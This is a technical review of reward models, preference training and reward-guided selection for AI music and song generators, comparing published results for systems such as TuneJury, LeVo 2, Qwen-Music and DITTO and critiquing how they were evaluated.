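TuneJury predicted the recorded choice in 71.9% of all 1,340 Music Arena pairs. Two members of its team judged 30 of those pairs and matched the recorded choice 63% and 70% of the time. TuneJury's slightly higher score does not show that it predicts better than people, because the margin of error on each person's figure is about 16 points either way, and the 30 pairs may have been harder or easier than the rest.

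As with MusicRL, a model could exceed even a precisely measured figure for one person. If the average of the two results is right and two people chosen at random agree on 67% of pairs, the same reasoning puts the best possible accuracy between 67% and 79%. The best predictors are within that range, so they may have anywhere from almost no room to improve to several percentage points.

The confidence ratings in CMI-Pref suggest that reward models can still improve. CMI-RM matched 67% of the choices that annotators made with low confidence and 82% of those made with high confidence. If people who are sure of a choice would usually make it again, most of the 18% it missed are the model's mistakes, not noise in the labels. To measure the highest possible accuracy directly, researchers would need many people to vote on each pair, which Music Arena doesn't do because its users write their own prompts.

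### Real recordings and pure tones

PAM includes 100 real recordings and 100 clips from each of four generators. Listeners gave the real recordings the highest average rating for musicality. TuneJury ranked the four generators in the same order as listeners, but put the real recordings third, below two versions of MusicGen.

Kim and colleagues point out that AIME was the only source of real recordings in TuneJury's training data. Those recordings were mostly amateur work, so TuneJury had little chance to learn how professional music compares in quality with generated music. Audiobox Aesthetics has the opposite gap, since its training data had no generated audio. *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) uses both SongEval, which is mostly generated, and a private collection of 1,569 Chinese songs, most of them made by people.

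TuneJury's scores are still somewhat related to how often people play real music. Among 106,401 tracks from FMA, a public dataset of recordings, the most-played tenth scored 1.5 points higher than the least-played tenth. The rank correlation between score and number of plays was only 0.29, and it may arise simply because better-known musicians have better recording equipment.

It also gives some absurd scores. A pure tone at 1,760 Hz scores −0.07, slightly above the average of −0.18 for 20 real recordings, although white noise (about −4) and silence (−1.05) score well below that average. A generator tuned hard on this reward might learn to exploit less obvious errors of the same kind.

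### Good music for which prompt?

TuneJury takes the prompt as an input but makes little use of it. On the PAM clips, its rank correlation was 0.610 with human ratings of musicality and only 0.253 with ratings of text adherence. Removing the prompt changed its choice in 8% of the held-out pairs and had little effect on accuracy.

Kim and colleagues suggest that voters may have cared more about the music than the prompt, or that text adherence may be harder to detect from the embeddings. The mixture of questions in the training data probably contributed too. In half of AIME's pairs, listeners chose the clip that matched the tags better, not the one they preferred. TuneJury was trained without labels showing which question each answer belonged to, so it had to fit one score to both.

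Subtracting TuneJury's score without the prompt from its score with the prompt did not isolate text adherence. On PAM, the difference had a correlation of −0.30 with the human ratings, so clips with a larger difference tended to be rated lower. A separate network, trained on about 700 clips to predict the part of the text-adherence ratings that musicality ratings don't explain, reached a correlation of 0.44. The embeddings therefore contain some of the necessary information, but a developer who uses TuneJury as a reward still needs a separate score for text adherence.

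CMI-RM gives separate scores for musical quality and for how well a clip follows its prompt, but the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.85. This is a problem when a clip is good music but ignores the prompt, because the scores tend to rise and fall together.

The prompt can matter for musicality too. A user who asks for a lo-fi track may enjoy a background hiss that would spoil a classical recording. When Ma and colleagues retrained CMI-RM without prompts, its accuracy on musicality fell from 75.6% to 70.2%. Nearly all the loss was in pairs with a reference recording, where accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points for prompts with only text, and rose by 4 for text with lyrics. Reference recordings apparently give the model much more information about what the user wants to hear than words do.

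### Ten seconds of a song

Audiobox Aesthetics splits a song into ten-second pieces, scores each one separately and averages the results, so shuffling the pieces would not change the song's score. The score can't reflect whether a chorus returns, the song builds to a climax or the last minute is unrelated to the first.

Ma and colleagues tested how the amount of audio given to CMI-RM affects its agreement with people's votes. On Music Arena pairs lasting one to two minutes, it matched 64% of votes when given only the first ten seconds of each track, 76% when it averaged its scores for ten-second pieces, and 81% when given up to two minutes at once. For longer tracks, averaging and using the first two minutes each matched 67%.

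The extra audio made little difference on CMI-Pref. For tracks longer than two minutes, the predictor scored 76% when given ten seconds of audio and 74% when given two minutes. This may be because the annotators listened to each clip for a median of 13.5 seconds, so a predictor could learn little from their choices about the structure of a whole song.

Length also affects the score itself. When Kim and colleagues shortened eight recordings from ten seconds to one, the average TuneJury score fell from −0.10 to −0.75. Developers should therefore compare clips of equal length, or the longer one may score higher just because it is longer.

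### New generators and anchor calibration

TuneJury's Music Arena data end in January 2026. TuneJury correctly predicted only 53.7% of 799 votes from the following two months, barely better than guessing. CMI-RM did little better, at 56.1%. Four of the 11 generators in those votes were new to TuneJury, including a version of ACE-Step, an open song generator.

A predictor may score all of a new generator's clips too high or too low. Kim and colleagues found that when voters preferred the other clip to ACE-Step's, TuneJury chose ACE-Step's 74% of the time. When voters preferred a clip from the medium MusicGen, TuneJury chose the other one 84% of the time. These figures may exaggerate the bias, because they cover only comparisons that ACE-Step lost or MusicGen won. If MusicGen usually loses, even a good predictor will miss most of its rare wins. Novelty can't be the whole explanation either,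 because MusicGen is an old generator that was in the training data.

Kim and colleagues propose a correction called anchor calibration. They leave TuneJury unchanged and subtract a constant from the scores of each generator. If r is a clip's score and β is the constant for the generator that made it, the corrected prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − β_A) − (r_B − β_B))

A program fits the constants to a small number of new votes, with a penalty for large values. Adding the same amount to every β would not change the predictions, so the β of one familiar generator, called the anchor, is fixed at zero.

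If a clip from a new generator scores 1.0 and a clip from the anchor scores 0.5, TuneJury gives the new clip a 62% chance of winning. If the votes show that the new generator's scores are 0.8 too high, the corrected difference is −0.3 and the chance falls to 43%.

Calibration with 100 votes raised accuracy from 55% to about 60% on the February and March votes that involved at least one familiar generator. Calibration with ten votes reached 57%, the same as retraining with 250 new votes. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 25-fold gain in data efficiency. The claim is fair for this experiment, but 57% is still low, and each test used only 299 pairs.

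The corrections also failed to carry over to the next month. Without calibration, TuneJury matched 64.0% of the votes from April. Its accuracy was 61.1% with constants fitted to 30 votes from February and March, and 64.2% with constants fitted to 598. If a generator's scores were too high by a fixed amount, the same correction should have kept working while that generator stayed in the arena. Some of the constants probably reflected the particular prompts and voters of those two months.

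Anchor calibration can help with leaderboards, which compare clips from different generators, but it can't improve a reward for preference tuning. When both clips come from the same generator, β_A equals β_B and the correction cancels out. GRPO also removes the correction, because it subtracts the average reward of a group of clips from one generator. If TuneJury gives higher scores to the wrong clips within a new generator's output, only better training data or better embeddings can fix that.

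## How do song generators balance lyrics, instructions and musicality?

Developers balance lyrics, instructions and musicality mainly through their choice of preference pairs and the order of training. They can keep only pairs in which the winner is better on every goal, or they can train for one goal after another. The most informative published comparison, on a song generator called LeVo 2, supports combining the two by training first for accurate lyrics and following instructions, then for musicality, and rejecting winners at each stage that do worse on the other goals.

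The goals conflict because a preference pair teaches the generator every difference between the winner and the loser. If a developer picks the more musical of two songs and that song skips a line of the lyrics, training on the pair makes skipped lines more likely. Picking the song with the more accurate lyrics risks making the output less musical, because flat singing can still deliver every word clearly.

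The usual measure of lyric accuracy is the phoneme error rate. A speech recognizer transcribes the singing, and a program compares the phonemes (speech sounds) in the transcript with those in the lyrics. If the lyrics contain 200 phonemes and the transcript has 12 wrong ones, 6 missing and 2 extra, the rate is 10%. The recognizer's mistakes also count, so a flawless performance can have a rate above zero.

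### One winner, several scores

Suppose a generator makes four songs from the same lyrics and prompt, and programs score each song from 0 to 10:

| Song | Musicality | Lyric accuracy | Prompt match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5.3 |

Ranked by average score, A is the winner and D is the loser. Training on this pair would make the songs more musical but the lyrics less accurate, because D has by far the best lyrics. If the winner must be better on every score, B over C is the only one of the six possible pairs that remains.

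The stricter rule avoids teaching the generator to sacrifice one goal for another, but it discards most of the data and never uses A, the most musical song. A weighted sum can sometimes give the same result, but someone has to choose the weights. Here, doubling the weight of lyric accuracy would make B the winner and C the loser. GRPO and similar methods need a single score for each song, so developers who use them can't avoid choosing weights by comparing pairs instead.

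### MR-FlowDPO

*MR-FlowDPO*, from December 2025, applies a strict form of the every-score rule to instrumental music. With no lyrics to score, it uses three rewards: text match, measured by a CLAP score; production quality, measured by Audiobox Aesthetics; and what its developers call semantic consistency.

The third uses HuBERT, a network designed for speech that learns by predicting hidden parts of recordings. The developers retrained it on music and grouped its internal features into 1,024 clusters. At each moment t of a clip, they turn the similarities between the clip's features and the cluster centres into probabilities p_t(c). The score is

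average over t of max log p_t(c)

where the maximum is over the clusters c. If the best cluster has a probability of 0.5 throughout, the score is −0.69, and if it has only 0.1, the score is −2.30. The score is therefore high when every moment clearly resembles a familiar kind of sound. Silence and noise can also score highly, so the developers set an upper limit as well as a lower one.

The reference model generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 descriptions, which gives 120 pairs per description. A pair qualified if the gap between its clips on one of three scores, the main score, was larger than the gap in 95% of pairs. The clip that won on the main score also had to lead on each of the other two by more than the median difference. If the three scores were unrelated, about one pair in 320 would qualify for a given main score. The developers kept 30,000 pairs for each main score, or 90,000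 in total.

During training, they also added the winner's scores to the text prompt, such as "Audio quality is 8.24". When generating new music, they put exceptionally high scores in the prompt to request that level of quality.

Professional annotators compared two tuned generators with their own reference models on 100 prompts, with five people judging each pair. The table gives the net win rate, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

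| | 400-million-parameter generator | 1-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 25.0 ± 12.0 | 16.7 ± 10.0 |
| Acoustic quality | 12.5 ± 12.4 | 43.3 ± 10.5 |
| Text adherence | 24.1 ± 11.6 | 1.9 ± 9.3 |
| Musicality | 20.4 ± 12.3 | 17.0 ± 10.3 |

With no ties, a net win rate of 25 points would mean winning 62.5% of comparisons. Neither generator got worse on any of the four questions, which is what the pairing rule is meant to achieve. However, two of the smaller generator's automatic scores worsened on the full set of 5,500 test prompts, with CLAP falling from 0.29 to 0.28 and FAD rising from 2.70 to 6.47.

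### Larger gaps, less steady rhythm

The developers also tuned the smaller generator with fewer rewards. They measured rhythmic stability by estimating the tempo in consecutive windows of 3.33 seconds and taking the standard deviation, so lower values mean a steadier beat:

| Rewards | CLAP score | Predicted production quality | Tempo variation (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 7.58 | 7.77 |
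| Text match | 0.38 | 7.80 | 8.40 |
| Text match and production | 0.35 | 8.33 | 8.06 |
| All three | 0.37 | 8.26 | 6.00 |

Optimizing for text match alone made the rhythm less steady. Adding the consistency reward fixed this and barely lowered the other scores. When the developers replaced that reward with predicted enjoyment from Audiobox Aesthetics, tempo variation rose to 8.19. A second score from the same predictor apparently rewarded much the same qualities as the first and did not keep the rhythm steady.

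A larger gap between winner and loser usually makes a label more reliable, but it can upset the balance between rewards. In a test without the every-score rule, the developers raised the minimum gap on the main score from the 25th to the 95th percentile. Predicted production quality rose from 7.95 to 8.07 and the CLAP score from 0.36 to 0.38. But tuning reduced tempo variation by only 4%, compared with about 15% at the lower minimum gap. The developers suspect that the text and production rewards dominated the training.

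In a separate comparison, adding the every-score rule lowered tempo variation from 6.84 to 6.00 and raised predicted production quality. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the version without the rule had a tempo variation of 6.84 here but 7.45 in the gap test, apparently with the same minimum gap and twice as much training. Without the scores in the prompt, tempo variation was 7.30, so much of the improvement in rhythm depended on asking for high scores, not on the pairs alone.

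The developers also collected 32,000 pairs labelled by people and compared them with 32,000 machine-labelled pairs from the same pool of clips. Human labels gave slightly higher predicted enjoyment (7.21 against 7.11), machine labels gave slightly higher predicted production quality (7.90 against 7.80), and the CLAP scores were equal. *MR-FlowDPO* presents this as evidence that machine labels work about as well, but the machine labels had an advantage because the developers used CLAP and the production predictor both to choose the pairs and to grade the results. A listening test between the two versions would be more convincing.

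### Training a song generator for one goal

Song generators also have to sing the lyrics correctly. Two open song generators, DiffRhythm+ and JAM, use SongEval scores as their reward, but these scores rate the music and not whether the sung words are right. *LeVo 2* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training a song generator for a single goal with several ways of combining goals.

LeVo 2 uses a language model to plan a song as tokens and a diffusion model to render the sound. The researchers started from one fine-tuned version of the language model and applied different kinds of preference training to it. Twenty music professionals who had not worked on the system rated full-length songs from 1 to 10, using 100 Chinese and 100 English songs per version. Gemini rated how well the songs matched the requested genre:

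| Preference training | Overall musicality | Genre match | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 5.65 | 10.59% |
| Musicality only | 5.23 | 5.59 | 11.41% |
| Lyrics only | 4.77 | 5.54 | 8.98% |
| Prompt match only | 4.71 | 6.12 | 10.63% |
| All three, mixed | 4.91 | 5.70 | 10.13% |
| All three, interpolated | 5.17 | 5.75 | 9.93% |
| Musicality only, fresh pairs | 5.29 | 5.23 | 11.68% |
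| Lyrics and prompt first, then musicality with fixed pairs | 5.21 | 5.87 | 9.42% |
| Lyrics and prompt first, then musicality with fresh pairs | 5.37 | 5.91 | 9.22% |

Training for any single goal improved that goal's measure but worsened another. Training for lyrics lowered musicality by a quarter of a point, and training for musicality raised the phoneme error rate by 0.8 percentage points.

Training on a mix of the three kinds of pairs, as the developers of an earlier generator called HeartMuLa did, made the generator less musical than it was before preference training. Its musicality of 4.91 is almost exactly the average of the three single-goal versions, 4.90, and its genre match and phoneme error rate are also close to those versions' averages. This fits Lei and colleagues' explanation that the goals push the generator in conflicting directions and the updates partly cancel, but they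 don't report measuring those updates directly.

Interpolation, the method used for the first LeVo, worked much better. It improved all three measures over the starting point, so training for several goals at once can succeed.

### LeVo 2's two stages

Lei and colleagues first trained the final version of LeVo 2 for controllability, by which they mean accurate lyrics and a good match with the prompt. A language model wrote 150,000 sets of lyrics, and LeVo 2 generated eight candidates for each, prompted with a text description, a reference recording or both.

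Programs scored the candidates in three ways. One looked for clusters of wrong, missing or added phonemes, which the researchers call hallucinations. A fine-tuned version of MuQ-MuLan measured the match with the prompt. A predictor inspired by SongEval and trained on 11,717 generated songs scored musical quality. After removing the worst tenth by prompt match and musical quality, the researchers used three rules to choose pairs:

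- If the loser has hallucinated lyrics, the winner must have clean lyrics, a higher musical score and a prompt match at least as good.
- If the loser matches the prompt poorly, the winner's similarity must be at least 0.15 higher, with clean lyrics and no loss of musical quality.
- If the musical scores differ by at least 0.5, the better song can win provided its lyrics are clean and its prompt match is no worse.

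These rules loosen the every-score rule, because the winner has to do at least as well as the loser on only some scores. They help explain why this stage raised musicality from 5.02 to 5.12, while training for lyrics or prompt match alone lowered it.

The second stage used DPO for musicality. The researchers call it semi-online because a copy of the generator produced new pairs during training and received the latest weights every 100 steps of the 5,000-step run. The copy generated ten songs for each of 160,000 new sets of lyrics, and the pair with the widest gap in musical score was used for training if that gap was above 0.2. The higher-scoring song also needed clean lyrics and a better prompt match than the other.

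Lei and colleagues found that experts agreed with the predictor 73% of the time at a gap threshold of 0.2, compared with 90% at 0.5. The second stage used the 0.2 threshold, so it accepted more wrong labels, though choosing the pair with the widest gap from ten songs should have kept many pairs well above that minimum.

The winner's lyrics and prompt match apparently aren't enough to preserve lyric accuracy and genre match during musicality training. When the researchers skipped the first stage and trained directly on fresh musicality pairs, the phoneme error rate rose to 11.68% and genre match fell to 5.23. After the first stage, the same kind of training left both almost unchanged. One possible reason is that most of these pairs contain two songs with clean lyrics, so they teach the generator little about avoiding mistakes, which matters less if it already makes few.

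### Is it the order or the fresh songs?

The table supports the use of fresh songs more strongly than the order of the stages. With fixed pairs in both stages, musicality reached 5.21, barely above the 5.17 from interpolation, though the lyrics were more accurate. Switching the second stage to fresh pairs raised musicality by another 0.16.

The researchers didn't test the reverse order, with musicality first and controllability second. They also don't give the number of training steps for the alternatives, so the two-stage versions may have had more preference training. MusicRL also did better when trained on its rewards in sequence than all at once, but this was probably because one reward was much easier to over-optimize than the others.

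Small differences in the table may not be real. Lei and colleagues report a margin of error within 0.05 for every rating. If the songs' average ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a sample of 200 songs would give a margin of error of about 0.14. The versions shared the same inputs, which makes comparisons between them more precise, but a gap like 5.29 to 5.37 is still too small to rely on.

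Fine-tuning on high-quality songs improved LeVo 2's musicality more than preference training did. Before preference training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the top 0.5% of songs in each category, chosen with their quality predictor, and its musicality rating rose from 4.61 to 5.02. The two preference stages together added 0.35. A last stage, which trained a separate module for the details of the voice and instruments, brought the rating to 5.48.

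### Three other recipes from 2026

Other recent song generators use different combinations of data and training methods:

| Generator | Source of preferences | Training after fine-tuning | Published test that isolates preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVo 2 | Automatic scores | Offline DPO, then semi-online DPO | Yes, with expert listeners |
| Qwen-Music | Automatic scores | Repeated DPO, then GSPO | No |
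| WanSong | Reward models trained on human choices | DPO, then ReFL | No |
| StepAudio 3 Music | Expert rankings | DPO | Yes |

#### Qwen-Music

*Qwen-Music Technical Report* describes training that moves from stable to more exploratory methods. After supervised fine-tuning, the generator repeatedly produces songs, and programs score them for musicality, genre and lyrics. DPO then trains the generator on preference pairs based on those scores. The report doesn't give the number of pairs or rounds.

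The last phase uses group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), an online method that, like GRPO, compares each output with others from the same prompt. The two methods differ in how they limit an update. GRPO looks at each token separately and compares its new probability with its old one. GSPO takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole sequence:

s = (p_new(song) / p_old(song))^(1/L)

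L is the number of tokens, and clipping limits the effect of s when it moves too far from 1. If an update makes one token 1.5 times as likely, another two-thirds as likely and leaves the rest unchanged, s is still 1. GRPO might clip the first token's change if the song's advantage is positive, or the second's if it is negative, while GSPO would clip neither. This suits a reward for a complete song, because the score applies to the whole sequence rather than to any particular token, and a three-minute song has 4,500 tokens at Qwen-Music's rate of 25 per second.

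The developers reserve this phase for musicality and audio quality because, they say, the earlier phases have already taught the generator to follow instructions. The order is similar to LeVo 2's, but this isn't independent confirmation, since Shun Lei and Zhiyong Wu contributed to both projects. Without a comparison of the model before and after each phase, we can't tell how much GSPO added.

#### WanSong

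WanSong is a diffusion model with about 25 billion parameters that outputs vocals and accompaniment as separate tracks. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* describes training it first with DPO and then with reward feedback learning (ReFL), a method from image generation. Three reward models, for musicality, lyrics and prompt match, provide the training signal, but the report doesn't explain how their scores are weighed against each other.

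ReFL takes advantage of the fact that a reward model is itself a neural network. A program can therefore calculate how a small change to the song would change the score, and pass that information back to the generator. The reward model needs a finished song, so the method estimates one from a partly noisy latent. In the notation of the earlier sections, the estimate is

ĥ = x + (1 − t) · v

where x is the current latent, v is the predicted velocity and t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (music). An error in v causes an error (1 − t) times as large in the estimated song. At t = 0.9 only a tenth of the error remains, but at t = 0.1 nine-tenths of it does, and the reward model would be scoring a poor guess.

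ReFL therefore works only near the end of generation, when the song's structure is mostly fixed. The developers use DPO first because it trains the model at every noise level and can improve the overall structure, and then use ReFL to refine the details.

They warn that ReFL is "more susceptible to being 'hacked.'" This is plausible because DPO compares complete songs that already exist, while ReFL can change a song in whatever way raises its score, including ways that exploit an error in the reward model without making the song sound better.

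One of WanSong's results could be an example of this. On SongBench, an automatic predictor of song quality, WanSong scored 6.17 for musicality, the same as Suno V5 and slightly above Suno V5.5 at 5.99. On the developers' musicality model, trained on 80,000 human-rated songs, WanSong scored 5.49, while the two Suno versions scored 4.18 and 4.31. The developers argue that their musicality model generalizes better because it learned from more songs. But they don't make clear whether it is separate from the reward model used in training, and the report has no listening test against rival systems that could resolve this.

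#### StepAudio 3 Music

The developers of StepAudio 3 Music relied on experts to balance these goals. According to *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, the experts ranked songs in groups of four, considering musicality, melody and harmony, the match with the instructions, the vocals and the sound quality. The developers then paired the best and worst song from each group and trained the model with DPO on about 2,000 of these pairs.

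Such a ranking can include qualities that automatic scores miss, and it gives the generator no formula to exploit. But it still combines the goals into a single order. An expert who loves song A in the first table might rank it above D despite the wrong words, and DPO would train the generator on that pair just as it would on one ranked by a weighted sum. With only 2,000 pairs, a few such choices could also influence training more than they would in LeVo 2's much larger set.

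### How much can we trust the developers' comparisons?

The developers ran most of these comparisons themselves, and some used the same kind of score for training and testing. Qwen-Music's musicality reward follows the rating schemes of SongBench and SongEval. Its developers report that it wins on 11 of the 12 measures from those benchmarks, though their table shows a loss on song structure and ties with Mureka V8 on memorability and naturalness. They also used the same speech recognizer to reward lyric accuracy and to measure it. StepAudio 3 Music's developers used SongBench to select songs for fine-tuning and to evaluate the finished model.

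Even phoneme error rates vary widely between reports. Suno V5 has a rate of 6.8% in Qwen-Music's tests, 12.4% in LeVo 2's and 22.8% in WanSong's. The lyrics, languages and speech recognizers differ, so rates from different reports can't be compared.

Listening tests by developers can also be too favourable. Fifty professional raters compared Qwen-Music with five commercial systems without knowing which was which. Qwen-Music also entered the Artificial Analysis arena under the name JazzCat. The table compares its share of votes in the developers' test with the share implied by the arena ratings that *Qwen-Music Technical Report* reproduces:

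| Opponent | Developers' test | Implied by the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Suno V5.5 | 50.3% | 42% |
| Mureka V8 | 58.3% | 47% |
| Suno V5 | 55.4% | 53% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 59.1% | 53% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 66.7% | 54% |

Qwen-Music does better in the developers' test every time. This doesn't mean the test was unfair. Half of its songs were in Chinese, while the arena ranking covers English vocals. All the systems also received lyrics and musical tags, the format Qwen-Music's language model was trained on. But whether Qwen-Music or Mureka V8 comes out ahead depends on the test.

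Lei and colleagues are more modest about their own system, LeVo 2, which their experts rated at 5.48 for overall musicality, below Suno V5 at 5.72 and Mureka V8 at 5.69. StepAudio 3 Music had a preliminary arena rating of 1,105, close to Qwen-Music's 1,116, even though its preference training was much simpler. The systems differ in too many other ways for this to show that 2,000 expert-ranked pairs are enough, but it gives some reason to doubt that a longer sequence of training methods is always worth the extra work.

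The automatic scores can even rank two versions of the same product in the wrong order. SongBench gives Suno V5 a higher musicality score than V5.5 in both Qwen-Music's and WanSong's tests. In the arena, V5.5 is 75 points ahead of V5, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons between them.

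## Can a reward improve music without retraining the generator?

A reward can improve a generator's output without retraining, but listeners have so far confirmed only a small improvement. The simplest method generates several clips and keeps the one with the highest reward. A more elaborate method uses the reward to search for better starting noise. Both add computing time to every clip rather than to training.

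### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection generates N clips for the same prompt, scores each one and keeps the best. It works with any generator and any score, including one with no derivative, such as a count of wrong lyrics.

The gains shrink as N grows because a new clip helps only if it scores higher than every earlier one. If the rewards are normally distributed, the best of 2 clips is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 1.03 for 4 clips, 1.42 for 8, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32. Going from 1 clip to 2 therefore adds 0.56 standard deviations, while the 16 extra clips needed to go from 16 to 32 add only 0.30.

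Choosing the clip with the highest reward raises listeners' liking less than it raises the reward. Suppose reward and liking both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 among one generator's clips. The highest-reward clip of 32 would then average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean in reward, but only 0.3 × 2.07 = 0.62 in liking. Listeners would prefer it to a random clip in about 67% of comparisons, compared with about 59% for the highest-reward clip of 4.

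Selection limits drift because a clip must be among the N candidates to be selected, so it can become at most N times as likely as before. The overrated drone from the first section, which the generator produced once in 10,000 attempts, would be selected from 32 candidates about 0.3% of the time, compared with 69% of the output after tuning with a weak KL penalty.

### Did annotators prefer the selected clips?

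Ma and colleagues tested selection with CMI-RM, their reward model for musicality and prompt match. MusicGen small and Stable Audio Open Small, a compact diffusion model, each generated ten 10-second clips for 2,183 prompts. (An appendix gives the number of prompts as 2,800.) The researchers kept the clip with the highest average of CMI-RM's two scores and graded it with other predictors:

| Generator | Clips to choose from | MuQ-MuLan score | Audiobox enjoyment | SongEval musicality |
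|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen small | 1 | 0.298 | 6.05 | 2.14 |
| MusicGen small | 3 | 0.323 | 6.41 | 2.21 |
| MusicGen small | 10 | 0.339 | 6.65 | 2.27 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 1 | 0.293 | 5.57 | 2.06 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 3 | 0.301 | 5.73 | 2.08 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 10 | 0.307 | 5.80 | 2.09 |

All the scores rose, though much less for Stable Audio Open Small. The MuQ-MuLan score is weak evidence because CMI-RM takes MuQ-MuLan embeddings as its input.

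Annotators then compared four versions for each of 50 prompts: a real recording, the best of ten clips, the best of three and a single clip. They consistently preferred the real recording. For MusicGen, they preferred the best of ten to the best of three (p = 0.016), but their preference for the best of three over a single clip could be due to chance (p = 0.10). If each comparison had 50 votes and no ties, these p-values would correspond to 33 and 30 wins.

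Selection made no convincing difference for Stable Audio Open Small. The best of three did not clearly beat a single clip (p = 0.24), and the best of ten lost to the best of three more often than it won (p = 0.89 in a test of whether the best of ten was better).

Even the MusicGen result is uncertain. Ma and colleagues ran four tests between levels of selection. If selection made no difference, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value this low about 6% of the time. They also list no significance test for the most useful comparison, the best of ten clips against a single clip.

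### TuneJury from 1 to 32 clips

Kim and colleagues ran a longer sweep with TuneJury, their reward model trained on human choices. They used 100 prompts from the Song Describer Dataset, a collection of captioned recordings, and asked four generators for instrumental music. The table gives the average reward of the selected clips:

| Generator | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
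| MusicGen medium | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| MusicGen large | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| AudioLDM 2 Music | −0.82 | −0.43 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 Turbo | −0.75 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.21 |

The reward cannot fall as N grows, because the first 16 candidates are still available when the program chooses from 32. This also explains why the gains look steadier here than in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where other predictors and listeners graded the clips.

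For MusicGen medium, the last doubling raised the reward a little over half as much as the first, as expected from the bell curve. For AudioLDM 2 and ACE-Step, it raised the reward only about a sixth as much as the first, so their best clips may be close to the highest reward these models can reach.

Selection can also make up for a smaller model. The better of two clips from MusicGen medium has a higher average reward than a single clip from MusicGen large, which has more than twice as many parameters.

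The CLAP score improved on all four generators up to N = 8, then mostly levelled off. On AudioLDM 2 it rose from 0.264 to 0.307, then fell to 0.297 at N = 32. These gains are only partly independent evidence, because TuneJury's inputs include CLAP embeddings.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, MusicGen medium's gain of 1.02 means the best of 32 clips should beat a single clip 73% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because choosing the highest of 32 scores favours clips that TuneJury overrates. Kim and colleagues didn't run a listening test to check.

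### DITTO: searching for better noise

If a diffusion sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, that noise and the prompt fully determine the clip. Best-of-N selection tries a few starting points at random, whereas Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024), in *DITTO*, search for a good one with gradients:

1. Draw random noise and run the sampler to get a finished clip.
2. Score the clip with a differentiable function, meaning one for which a program can calculate how a small change in the clip would change the score.
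3. Carry the gradient back from the score, through every sampling step, to the starting noise.
4. Change the noise slightly in the direction that improves the score, and run the sampler again.

With h_N for the starting noise and h_0 for the finished clip, as in the section on diffusion models, the method looks for

h_N* = argmin L(f(h_0), y), where h_0 = Sampler(h_N, c)

Here c is the prompt, f extracts a feature of the clip, y is the target for that feature, and L measures the error. To maximize a reward r instead, we can replace L with −r(h_0, c), which needs no target.

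Suppose the starting noise is a single number z, and the sampler turns it into a clip that is 3z decibels louder than average. We want the clip to be 3 decibels louder, but z starts at 0.2, which makes it only 0.6 decibels louder. The squared error is 5.76, and its derivative with respect to z is 2 × (0.6 − 3) × 3 = −14.4. With a step size of 0.05, z increases by 0.72, to 0.92, and the next clip is 2.76 decibels louder than average. Real starting noise has thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

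DITTO scores the real output and changes only the noise for one clip, whereas WanSong's reward feedback learning scores an estimate of the output and updates the generator's weights.

#### The memory problem

Calculating the gradient requires the network's intermediate results from every sampling step. The results from just two or three steps can exceed a graphics processor's memory.

Novack and colleagues use gradient checkpointing to reduce memory use. The program stores only the noisy clips passed between steps. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time to recover that step's intermediate results, uses them to compute the gradient, and then discards them. It therefore needs only enough memory for a single step plus the stored clips, but it runs the network twice per step.

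#### Musical controls and rewards

*DITTO*'s targets were musical controls: a loudness curve, a melody, a structure such as ABA, and audio that extends, loops or fills a gap in an existing clip. Novack and colleagues left out rhythm because it would have required passing gradients through a very long chain of calculations in a beat detector.

A search that matches a control, such as a melody, can stop once the melody matches, because no error is left to reduce. A reward has no such end point, so the search can continue after the music has stopped improving. The formula also doesn't keep the noise similar to the random noise the generator was trained on.

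### DITTO-2: a faster search

DITTO takes 10 to 20 times as long as the music lasts, or one to two minutes for a six-second clip. *DITTO-2* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2024) speeds this up by training a copy of the generator to turn noise into a finished clip in one step, a process called distillation. It uses the one-step copy to search for good starting noise, then generates the final clip from that noise in up to eight steps for better quality.

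If the search takes K rounds and the sampler takes T steps, this reduces the number of operations from about 4KT to K + T. The factor of 4 arises because rerunning steps to save memory doubles the count, and classifier-free guidance doubles it again by running the network both with and without the prompt to strengthen the prompt's effect. With 50 rounds and 20 steps, the count falls from 4,000 to 70. The measured speed-up was only 10 to 20 times, presumably because the count leaves out work such as turning the output into sound. It was still enough to generate music faster than it plays.

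Distillation took 32 GPU-hours. The final stage also involves a trade-off. The search finds noise that suits a one-step sampler, so the more steps the final stage uses, the less closely the clip matches the control.

*DITTO-2* also includes a reward, the CLAP score, which Novack and colleagues maximized to make a generator with no text input follow text prompts. They call its text control state of the art, but they also measure text adherence with the CLAP score, so they evaluate the search on the same score it optimizes.

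### What happened when TuneJury was the target?

Kim and colleagues applied the DITTO method to two generators with TuneJury as the reward. They used five rounds of search and eight sampling steps, and measured the distance to 706 real recordings with MAD, where lower is closer:

| Generator | Reward | MAD | CLAP score | Prompts with a higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 | 100 of 100 |
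| Stable Audio Open Small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 | 19 of 30 |

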